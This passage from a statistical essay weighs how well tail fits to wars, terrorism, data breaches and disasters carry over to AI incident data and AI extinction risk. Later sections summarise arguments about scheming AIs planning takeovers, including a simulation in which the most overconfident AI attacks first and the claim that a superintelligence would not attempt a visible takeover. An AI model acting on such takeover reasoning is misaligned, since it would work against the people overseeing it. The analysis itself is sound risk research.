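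The way incidents are classified and the kinds of incidents reported also change over time. The OECD switched to language models for classification in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older entries since. The MIT tracker's scale has grown from ten types of harm to 13, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. A severity distribution fitted to the whole period would mix robot accidents with deepfake scams in proportions that no longer apply.

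Duplicates are another problem, especially in the OECD monitor. The software collects articles about an event for four days, and later articles may become a separate entry. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general trend stories from 77 matching OECD entries for 2025, only three individual cases remained. On 1 December 2026, a breach of Canadian government networks seems to appear twice, once on its own and once in the same entry as the simulated break-in. The worst events attract the most follow-up stories, so they are probably the most likely to appear more than once.

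Exposure is often unknown too. Mengesha and colleagues could not establish a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failures.

### One event among thirteen

A single doubtful entry can change a tail fit considerably. Suppose a database holds 12 incidents with at least six deaths each: 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 13, 16, 20 and 28. The Hill estimator, with the usual half-death correction for whole-number counts, gives an alpha of 1.57. The table shows the effect of adding one incident with 120 deaths, and of mistakenly listing it twice.

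| Data | Estimated alpha | Mean deaths per incident under the fit | Chance that an incident kills 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 incidents | 1.57 | 15 | 1 in 3,500 |
| With the 120-death incident | 1.21 | 32 | 1 in 540 |
| With that incident listed twice | 1.01 | 440 | 1 in 190 |

One extra incident doubles the expected number of deaths and makes a disaster with 1,000 deaths more than six times as likely. A duplicate brings alpha almost down to 1, where the mean becomes infinite.

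The standard error of the first estimate is 0.45, so the drop from 1.57 to 1.21 could be due to chance. The first fit also gives about a 10% chance that at least one of 13 incidents would kill 120 or more people. But a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for doubt about whether an event belongs in the data.

### The strike on a school in Minab

This doubt arises in a real case. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

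Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

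The databases' definitions leave it unclear whether the strike counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database accepts allegations, so the press reports might be enough for the strike to qualify. But its editors also consider whether the harm would probably have happened without AI, which is hard to judge here. Planners might have chosen the same building from the same outdated intelligence, in which case AI made little difference. But if they would have checked the target more carefully with fewer to get through, AI contributed to the deaths even if the software made no mistake about the school.

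The Lion Air crash raises a different doubt, because the flight-control software followed fixed rules and many engineers would not call it AI. Anyone fitting a tail distribution to AI-related deaths would therefore have to make debatable decisions about at least two of the largest values.

An analyst can at least publish the forecast with and without such events. Someone who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right could also average them. In the invented example, the average is about a 1 in 940 chance that an incident kills 1,000 people or more.

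### A sudden rise in frequency

The number of incidents can also change too quickly for a model fitted to past data to predict. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI was suspected in many of the breaches. At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most about 107 reports in 16 days, and a Poisson model fitted to that rate would have given 830 a probability close to zero.

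These reports went to a regulator, so changes in press interest affect them less than the incident databases. The reports still don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. A single flaw in widely used software could also produce hundreds of reports at once, so the breaches may not be independent events.

If breach severity has a power-law tail with an alpha of 1.5, eight times as many breaches would make the typical worst one four times as large. But the mix of victims may have changed too. Cheap automated attacks might reach many small firms that were not worth the effort before, which would lower the average severity while leaving the danger to large firms unchanged. A forecaster can see the new frequency within weeks, but may need years of data on large breaches to tell whether the tail has changed.

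## Tail fits for wars, accidents and weather, and where they failed

Researchers who study wars, terrorist attacks and data breaches have counts of deaths or stolen records for each event over a long period, which AI incident databases lack. Some published forecasts that have since been compared with later events. Forecasters of rain, heat and earthquakes have even longer experience, and several of their worst failures have a clear cause.

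### Wars between states

In the 1940s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars break out at random at a constant rate. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested both ideas on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.91 years. The smallest killed 1,000 soldiers, the minimum for inclusion in the dataset, and the largest, the Second World War, killed 16.6 million.

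*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that Richardson's model fits well. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths are consistent with a power law with an alpha of 0.53 ± 0.07 (1.53 for the density), and the gaps between wars are consistent with random timing.

Under this model, a century has a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War. Clauset gives that figure an error of one percentage point, which is far too small to reflect the uncertainty in alpha. In a rough version of the calculation, a century has about 52 wars, of which about 28 exceed 7,061 deaths. Each of those 28 has a probability of (16.6 million/7,061)^(−0.53), or 1.6%, of reaching 16.6 million deaths, so the chance of at least one is about 37%. That chance falls to 14% if alpha is two standard errors higher and rises to 74% if it is two standard errors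 lower.

Clauset used the model to examine the "long peace", the scarcity of large wars since 1945. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers. Ten such wars began from 1914 to 1939, but only five from 1940 to 2003. Even so, 62% of the histories he simulated with a constant risk contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the second period, and 11% contained one at least as violent as the first. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

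There have been so few large wars that the test could easily miss a real decline in risk, and Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. A few years without a severe AI incident would be even weaker evidence that AI incidents had become less severe.

It is surprising that a constant model fits at all, given how much populations, weapons and the number of states have changed since 1823. Clauset has no explanation, but he raises the possibility of coincidence, with more wars elsewhere offsetting peace among European powers.

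*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how wars become so large. It uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and treats each year's total as the previous year's multiplied by a random factor. In civil wars, a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. A few large rises in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one, and models without escalation did not produce wars as large as the real ones.

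Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states did not. This is a reason to expect the tail to bend downwards for civil wars and to continue for wars between states, at least for some distance past the data. Even with the mechanism known, forecasts of the final size of wars still going on in 2008 were enormously uncertain.

### A limit on the number of deaths

An alpha below 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for war deaths because no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their fit. They collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and scaled the death tolls to the world population of 2015. They then transformed each toll Y:

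φ(Y) = L − H ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

Here L is the lower threshold and H is the world population, 7.2 billion. The formula barely changes the death tolls of most recorded conflicts. For example, 73 million becomes about 73.4 million. Larger tolls change more, with 3.6 billion becoming about 5 billion, and the result grows without limit as Y approaches H. Cirillo and Taleb could therefore fit an ordinary unbounded tail to the transformed values and convert the answer back into deaths.

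The fit gave a xi of 1.59, or an alpha of 0.63. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths in the scaled data, it implied a mean of 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. Cirillo and Taleb call the higher figure the shadow mean. Past averages are lower because the rare conflicts that would raise them most are usually missing from the record.

The heavy tail itself seems well established. Historians' death tolls are often unreliable. For example, the figure of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeatedly refitted the tail after randomly dropping up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and xi stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the fits.

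The shadow mean is much less certain. No recorded conflict killed more than 19% of the world's population, yet conflicts above that level contribute more than half of the shadow mean. The transformation prevents impossible death tolls, but it still assumes that the power law continues almost up to the death of everyone, which no data can test.

### Terrorism and September 11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether an attack as large as September 11, 2001 was surprising given the rest of the record. Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people, about six times as many as the next largest, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500. They removed the New York attack from the data.

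They then drew 10,000 datasets at random from the remaining attacks, fitted a tail to each and calculated the chance of at least one attack killing at least 2,749 people. The power law had an alpha of about 1.4 above ten deaths. They could not distinguish it from a lognormal or a stretched exponential using the data, so they reported all three. A stretched exponential has a lighter tail than a power law but a heavier one than an exponential.

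| Tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

September 11 was not a freak event by any of these figures. The finding also held when Clauset and Woodard used only attacks up to 1998, so an analyst could have seen the danger three years before the attack. This is probably the best case for tail fits in this field, although nobody made the forecast at the time.

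Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021. Depending on the shape of the tail, it was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000 (the 2007 level), and 64% to 94% with 10,000. The number of attacks therefore mattered even more than the shape of the tail, and it is also hard to predict. It rose 20-fold from 1999 to 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share of attacks that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8%.

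No attack that large happened in those ten years. At 2,000 attacks a year, the chance of that outcome was 54% under the power law and 81% under the lognormal, so it does little to distinguish the two models. The same power law implied a more than 90% chance of at least one attack with 1,000 deaths. In 2014, the Islamic State's massacre of recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq killed well over 1,000 people.

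*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a reply in the same journal, questions forecasts based only on the past. A forecast made this way in 1864 would have put the expected number of US presidents assassinated in office over the next 40 years at zero, but three were. The example is a little unfair to tail fits, which are designed to assign a nonzero probability to events larger than any on record. But a fit to the sizes of known kinds of attack can't anticipate a new kind. The reply also points out that attacks cluster, which violates the assumption of independence.

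### Data breaches

Data breaches are closer to AI incidents, because both depend on fast-changing technology and the data cover only a short period. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 breaches since 2000. The sizes of breaches with more than 70,000 stolen records followed a power law with an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of breaches grew explosively until mid-2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same.

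If alpha is 0.7, the total number of stolen records grows like time to the power 1/0.7 even when breaches occur at a constant rate, because a longer period usually includes a larger worst breach. Doubling the period typically multiplies the total by 2.7, so breaches can appear to be getting worse even though their rate and size distribution haven't changed.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, make a similar argument against alarming industry reports. They modelled 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no growth in size or frequency. One report's figures implied that exposed records had risen 282% in a year. In their simulations, which had no trend, about 18% of year-to-year changes were rises that large. A lognormal fitted the sizes best, although the largest breaches deviated from it.

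Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the tail of breach sizes was becoming heavier. They combined two databases covering many countries and kept the 619 breaches since 2007 with more than 50,000 records. The tail exponent, alpha, fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They also estimated an upper limit of about 200 million records for a single breach and expected that limit to grow by half within five years.

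A breach 15 times larger had already happened. In October 2017 Yahoo's parent company announced that a 2013 attack had affected all 3 billion Yahoo accounts, according to DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017). The company had previously put the number at 1 billion. The table applies the three fits to US breaches that became public in the three years from September 2015, a period that includes the announcement.

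| Fit | Chance of a breach of at least 3 billion records |
|---|---|
| Power law with an upper limit of 200 to 300 million | none |
| Lognormal of Edwards and colleagues | about 1 in 300 |
| Power law with an alpha of 0.7 and no limit | about 1 in 15 |

The estimated limit turned a very uncertain forecast into a confident and wrong one. It looked well supported because the largest breaches in the data came close to it, but the data didn't include the Yahoo breach. That one breach can't prove the unlimited power law is right, which must also end somewhere because no company holds an infinite number of records.

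Revisions can also lower an estimate. Edwards and colleagues mention a breach at the firm Court Ventures that early reports put at 200 million records and later ones at 3.1 million.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) separated hacks from other breaches and found that hacks were becoming more frequent and more severe. That separation may explain part of the disagreement, since nearly two-thirds of the breaches that Edwards and colleagues studied involved negligence, such as a lost laptop. It can't explain all of it, because Edwards and colleagues also found no trend in malicious breaches alone.

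In the second quarter of 2018, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette forecast how many data records hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of the year. Their median was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The actual number was near the median, but the range was so wide that a single result could hardly have shown the forecast to be wrong.

### Rain in Vargas

In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day on the coast of Vargas state in Venezuela. This was almost three times the previous record, and the floods and landslides killed an estimated 30,000 people. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating Catastrophes through Extreme Value Modelling*, examined why earlier analyses had given no cause for concern. The standard method fitted a Gumbel distribution, which fixes xi at zero, to the yearly maxima.

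This choice can greatly change the estimated chance of an extreme value. Suppose, in round numbers, that the yearly maximum has a location of 50 mm and a scale of 21 mm, so 410 mm is about 17 scale units above the location. The yearly chance of exceeding 410 mm is e^(−17.1), or about 1 in 28 million, under the Gumbel distribution. If xi is 0.2, the chance is (1 + 0.2 × 17.1)^(−5), or about 1 in 1,700. Fifty years of maxima determine xi only to within about 0.1 either way, which is barely enough to distinguish these two tails.

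Coles and Pericchi reanalysed the older data using all the available daily measurements. They estimated the shape parameter instead of fixing it, and allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. The storm then looked far more plausible, though still rare. A better analysis could have changed what engineers and planners prepared for, although it would not have predicted the date.

### Heat above the upper limit

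A fit that leaves xi free can still fail. In the June 2021 heatwave in western North America, the Canadian village of Lytton reached 49.6 °C. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021* (Philip et al., 2022) fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the region's yearly maximum temperatures up to 2020, letting the distribution shift with global warming. The estimated xi was negative, which implies an upper limit, and the region's 2021 maximum was above it.

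The fit therefore gave zero probability to a heatwave that had just happened. Philip and colleagues added the heatwave to the data and estimated that such an event occurs about once in 1,000 years in the current climate, with great uncertainty. Including it removes the contradiction but introduces selection bias, because researchers did the analysis only after seeing how extreme the year was.

An estimated limit is very sensitive to xi. In the Milan example, a xi of −0.34 gave a limit of 38.8 °C, but with the same threshold and scale, a xi of −0.2 would give 42.3 °C. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature Extremes* (Zeder et al., 2023) tested the method on simulated climates, where each estimate could be compared with a much longer record. Fits to short records generally underestimated the most extreme temperatures.

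### The largest earthquake in Tohoku

Before 2011, Japan's official assessments assumed that earthquakes off the Tohoku coast would reach about magnitude 8. In March 2011 an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck there, and the tsunami killed some 18,000 people. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant the water rose to about 14 metres, but the plant's owner had planned for about six.

With each unit of magnitude, earthquakes release about 32 times as much energy and become about ten times rarer. Their energy therefore follows a power law with an alpha of about 2/3. As with war deaths, the average depends heavily on the assumed limit, here the maximum magnitude. Raising it from 8 to 9 roughly triples the long-run average energy released.

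The assumed limit for Tohoku came mainly from a few centuries of local earthquakes, but the largest ones may be many centuries apart. McCaffrey's *Global Frequency of Magnitude 9 Earthquakes* (2008) had warned that the record was too short to rule out a magnitude 9 in any subduction zone, where one plate slides under another. After the disaster, Kagan and Jackson's *Tohoku Earthquake: A Surprise?* (2013) compared plate movement with the energy earthquakes release, and estimated a maximum of magnitude 9.0 to 9.7 for subduction zones and about one magnitude 9 every 400 years in the Tohoku area.

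### Ultimate records in athletics

In *Records in Athletics Through Extreme-Value Theory*, Einmahl and Magnus (2008) estimated the best possible results in 14 events from athletes' personal bests. A negative xi makes sense here because human performance should have a limit. They put that limit at 9.29 seconds for the men's 100 metres and 2:04:06 for the men's marathon.

The marathon limit was broken in less than a year, when Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008. Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in 2023, about 3% faster than the limit. The limit for the 100 metres still stood after Usain Bolt's 9.58 in 2009, but it was so far below the existing record that it was hard to break.

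Einmahl and Magnus estimated what was possible under the conditions of their time, so a later record does not strictly refute their estimate. Prize money then drew more fast runners to the marathon, and shoes with stiff carbon plates arrived in the following decade. Gebrselassie beat the limit before those shoes existed, so sampling error or earlier changes must also have played a part. AI methods change much faster than running shoes, and a ceiling for AI models estimated from current methods has the same weakness.

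### Dragon kings and nuclear accidents

The physicist Didier Sornette calls an extreme event a "dragon king" if it is produced by a different mechanism than smaller events, such as a small fault growing into a runaway process. A tail fitted to the smaller events would then underestimate the largest ones, even if it matched the smaller events well. Sornette also argues that dragon kings may be partly predictable, because the runaway process can give warning signs.

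In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette applied the idea to 175 nuclear incidents and accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the median cost fell by more than two thirds, but the tail became extremely heavy, with an alpha of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The researchers found signs of a separate runaway regime in both costs and radiation releases.

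They also found that the official severity scale hides this regime because it stops at 7, the rating given to both disasters. A rating that reflected their costs would be 10 or 11. The AI severity ratings that stop at 5 have the same defect.

Dragon kings are hard to identify because an ordinary heavy tail also produces isolated, very large events. Under a power law, the largest event is at least r times the second-largest with probability r^(−α). September 11 was 5.5 times as deadly as the Sinjar bombing, and a ratio at least that large has about a 9% chance when α is 1.4. Clauset and Woodard therefore saw no need for a separate explanation.

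The nuclear costs are even less remarkable by this standard. In more than a third of samples with an alpha of 0.55, the two largest events cost at least five times as much as all the others combined. The dominance of two events is therefore weak evidence for a second mechanism. The engineering evidence is better, because a melted core and a failed containment building cause kinds of damage that a minor leak does not.

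It is too easy to explain a failed forecast by calling the event a dragon king afterwards. The idea is more useful beforehand, as a reason to look for processes that could escalate out of control. For AI, a self-spreading cyberattack would be a candidate, and its severity might have little to do with that of ordinary chatbot errors.

### Where the forecasts held

Edwards and colleagues fitted their model to data breaches up to September 2014 and simulated the next twelve months. During those months, the health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records, the dating site Ashley Madison 37 million and the US government's personnel office 21.5 million. The total stayed within the model's 95% interval, but breaches as large as Anthem's and Ashley Madison's occurred together in only about 1% of simulations.

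The successful forecasts all covered a short period, or one like the period the data came from. They gave wide intervals, and the events being forecast were at most a few times larger than the largest on record.

The terrorism study also had enough data to extrapolate as far as it did. About 1,000 attacks killed ten or more people, and an attack with 2,749 deaths is about 2,600 times rarer than those. The condition from Padoan and Rizzelli's proof compares the logarithm of that rarity, 7.9, with the square root of the number of exceedances, about 32. In the example with 30 AI incidents, the logarithm was 10.4 and the square root was 5.5.

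### Failure modes and how to check for them

Most of these failures could have been checked for at the time. Some checks need only another fit or a simulation, but checking for assumed limits and separate mechanisms requires knowledge from outside the data. For events disclosed late, a check can show only how fragile the fit is, because nobody outside Yahoo could have known in 2015 how large its breach was.

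| Failure | Case | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst fixed the shape of the tail | Rain in Vargas | Let xi vary and report the forecast at both ends of its interval |
| A short record gave too low a limit | Heatwave of 2021 | Simulate records of the same length from a known distribution and count how often the estimated limit is too low |
| Experts assumed a limit from local history | Tohoku earthquake | Compare similar places and repeat the forecast with a higher limit |
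| Conditions drifted | Men's marathon | Fit early and late data separately, and compare the number of records with the 1/n law |
| The largest event was missing or misreported | Yahoo breach | Change the largest values by as much as past revisions did, then refit |
| The number of events changed | Terrorism after 1999 | Forecast frequency separately, under several scenarios |
| Several tails fitted equally well | September 11 | Publish the forecast from every tail that the data do not reject |
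| Most of the answer came from beyond the data | Shadow mean of war deaths | Calculate how much of the result comes from events larger than any on record |
| A second mechanism may have produced the largest events | Nuclear accidents | Study how small failures could run away, and test whether the smaller events predict the largest |

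## Whether small AI harms say anything about catastrophes

No historical record can contain a disaster that killed everyone, so anyone who estimates the chance of human extinction from data has to extrapolate from smaller disasters. This is reasonable if the same process produces disasters of every size. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether it does.

### An argument from war deaths

*Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) reviews charities that work on AI risk. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dickens roughly guessed a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 20% chance that superintelligent AI, which would far surpass humans at almost everything, arrives within ten years. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years, and argued that this was impossibly high.

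Grilo started from power laws fitted to battle deaths, which he said had an average tail exponent of 1.60. Under such a law, a disaster that kills at least a given number of people has a 10^(−1.60), or 2.5%, chance of killing at least ten times that number. Disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity should therefore be about 40 times as common as disasters that kill everyone. Grilo divided the 6% chance of a disaster that kills everyone by 2.5% and got an impossible 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity.

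Grilo's exponent of 1.60, which Dickens didn't question, is the wrong one. It is an average over six papers and a book, whose estimates range from 1.35 to 1.74. Clauset's estimate of 1.53 is typical, and it is the exponent of the density, so the chance of exceeding a given size falls with an exponent of only 0.53. Clauset's data confirm this. Of his 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, 24 had at least 26,625. A tail exponent of 0.53 predicts 25 such wars, while 1.53 predicts seven.

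With the correct exponent of 0.60, a disaster that reaches a given size has a 25% chance of reaching at least ten times that size. The implied chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity then falls from 239% to 24%, which resolves the contradiction.

Even 239% would not have been strictly impossible, because dividing by 2.5% gives the expected number of disasters, which can exceed one. The table instead shows the chance of at least one disaster, assuming that disasters strike independently at a constant rate and that the chance of extinction in ten years is 6%. It includes an exponent of 1 because *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* reports that past catastrophes killing at least 1% of the population became about ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in the death rate.

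| Tail exponent | Chance of a disaster killing at least 10% of humanity | Expected number killing at least 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (Grilo's figure) | 91% | 98 |
| 1.00 (past catastrophes) | 46% | 6 |
| 0.60 (war deaths, corrected) | 22% | 1 |

A better version of Grilo's argument uses much smaller disasters, which people can count. If AI disasters follow the power law for wars, with an exponent of 0.60, one that kills at least 8,000 people, a millionth of humanity, should be about 4,000 times as common as extinction. A 6% chance of extinction in ten years would then imply about 25 such disasters a year. No single AI accident or attack on that scale is known. Either the chance of extinction is far below 6%, or AI disasters don't follow that power law at a constant rate.

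Dickens rejects the power law because he thinks superintelligent AI will kill either everyone or no one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity in the next ten years at around 0.1%, whereas the corrected power law gives about 17% for a disaster that kills at least a tenth but not everyone. His 6% estimate also depends on AI that doesn't exist yet, so evidence of harm from present systems can't refute it.

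### The chance that the fitted model is wrong

Grilo had fitted a power law to public forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes and got a much lower estimate, a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction would cause extinction before 2100. Dickens replied that even someone 99% confident in this model should get most of their estimated extinction risk from other models.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of this reply. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind an estimate is sound. Then

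P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A published risk estimate gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument A behind the estimate is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

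Grilo's power-law fit gives an extinction risk of 0.004%. Suppose that fit gets 99% of the weight, and the other models, which get 1%, give an average risk of 10%. The total is then 0.99 × 0.004% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.104%, which is 26 times the fitted figure. The power law contributes more than half of the total only if the other models average less than 0.4%.

Ord and colleagues argue that an unsound argument for an extremely low risk estimate is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. They also present evidence that serious errors are common enough to matter. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

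The formula shows that a power-law fit cannot establish a 0.004% risk by itself, since few people could be more than 99% sure that the fit applies to AI. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, because P(X | not A) is a matter of judgement. The second term can also be tiny if someone has good reasons to think that superintelligent AI could not kill everyone. A second, independent argument for safety also helps, because both arguments would have to fail.

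Dickens added that uncertainty about the exponent should raise the estimate even within the model. Padoan and Rizzelli's averaging had this effect on the 30-incident example.

### Whether the tail thins out before extinction

Grilo answered that a power law probably overstates extinction risk, because real tails usually fall faster as severity rises. Under a pure power law, a disaster that has killed 8 billion people is as likely to reach 16 billion deaths as one that has killed 4 billion is to reach 8 billion, but the world has only about 8 billion people.

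Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, used yearly conflict deaths as a share of world population from 1400 to 2000. He fitted up to 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years. The median estimate of the yearly extinction risk was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5%. He rejected the 5% figure because, at that risk, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries.

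He then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years. The estimated yearly extinction risk was about 1 in 100,000 when he used years in which conflict killed at least about 0.1% of humanity. It fell to about 1 in 100 billion when he used only the worst 32 years.

Those 32 years hold less information than they seem to. The highest values come from the early seventeenth century, and Grilo attributes them to the Thirty Years' War. A single war could therefore account for much of the far tail, and its years are not independent observations. The ranking of the years also depends on a correction for unrecorded deaths, which raises the figures for that war more than elevenfold. Without the correction, the world wars have the highest values. It relies on estimates by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data and called these estimates "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

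Clauset also objects to dividing war deaths by world population. There is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population, and because population has risen so much, dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to have declined.

If some process kills everyone once it passes a certain point, probability is concentrated at the upper limit on deaths, and the tail need not thin out below that limit. Dickens expects this of superintelligent AI, so Grilo's findings about wars are only weak evidence against his view.

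### A catastrophe without smaller versions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain the reasoning behind an all-or-nothing view in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). They argue that damage doesn't grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human don't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

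Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to stop it. Any visible AI disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system. They accept that such disasters may happen and might help people prepare. But these disasters would be a different kind of event from a takeover, so we could learn little about the chance of a takeover from their sizes.

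Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the response to COVID-19 as a precedent. Scientists still debate whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but that possibility did not lead governments to end research that makes viruses more dangerous.

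This argument's weak point is that it depends on a gap between harmless systems and unbeatable ones. An AI could have the motive to seize power, and the ability to do serious damage, well before it could win. If such systems exist for years, the argument holds only if something keeps all of them from trying.

### The most overconfident AI moves first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, is named after a video game character who charges into battle before his team is ready. It argues that an AI planning to take over must estimate when it is strong enough. If many AIs make this estimate, the most overconfident one will attack first and probably fail in public.

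In titotal's simplest simulation, 1,000 scheming AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and the estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack typically comes after 3.8 years. This is an extreme value problem because the lowest of the 1,000 estimates determines when the first attack happens, even though the average AI estimates correctly.

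The result still holds with far fewer AIs. Each has an even chance of underestimating the time it needs, so the chance that none of them underestimates it is 1 in 1,024 with ten AIs and 1 in 8 with three.

However, the simulation treats the AIs' errors as independent. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar data, would tend to make the same mistakes, so the number of AIs matters less than how differently they reason. If the errors of the 1,000 AIs had a correlation of 0.9, the chance that none attacked too early would be about 1 in 7, roughly the same as for three independent AIs.

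The speed of progress matters too. In another simulation, titotal released new models over 50 years, during which the required preparation fell from 100 years to one and the errors fell from ten years to 0.1. A well-prepared late model then attacked before the overconfident early ones. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead of 100, an unprepared AI again attacked first. titotal accepts that an AI that improved itself extremely fast could skip the stage of failed attacks, but considers this very unlikely.

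Warnings could also come from people misusing AI. Far more people want to rob a bank or seize a company than to rule the world, and those goals need less capable AI, so titotal expects attacks on smaller targets to succeed first. AI systems without harmful goals could also kill people by malfunctioning. The argument for early failures therefore doesn't depend entirely on AIs that scheme, although accidents and crimes are weaker evidence of whether an AI would attempt a takeover.

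titotal expects a strong public reaction to any of these events. The September 11 attacks changed airport security for decades, and Chernobyl slowed nuclear power around the world despite a fairly low death toll. Such a reaction would also spoil later forecasts. If governments banned advanced AI after the first disaster with 1,000 deaths, the record would stop there, and nobody could tell whether worse events would have followed.

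### Harms that accumulate

Small harms could also help cause a catastrophe, apart from any use as data for estimating how severe one might be. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, disruptions such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust. A modest shock then sets off failures that spread between systems, and civilisation doesn't recover.

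This account also undermines a tail fit, but for a different reason: the harm from an incident depends on how much damage earlier incidents have done, so severities are neither independent nor identically distributed. The event that triggers the collapse could start out no larger than dozens of earlier ones, so an analyst who looked only at the size of each initial fault would see nothing unusual.

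Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so the hypothesis does not give a probability of collapse. Societies also repair damage and learn from it. Researchers could still look for growing fragility by checking whether similar shocks spread further or take longer to recover from than they used to.

### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect sudden transitions with extreme value theory. The model has a randomly varying control parameter c and a critical threshold c*. (Perrier calls the parameter alpha, but it is unrelated to the tail exponent.) Below the threshold, the AI system stays in a safe state and the damage Y is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears, the system moves to a harmful state x, and the damage increases with x.

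The theorem states that for large damage y,

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c* + η(y))

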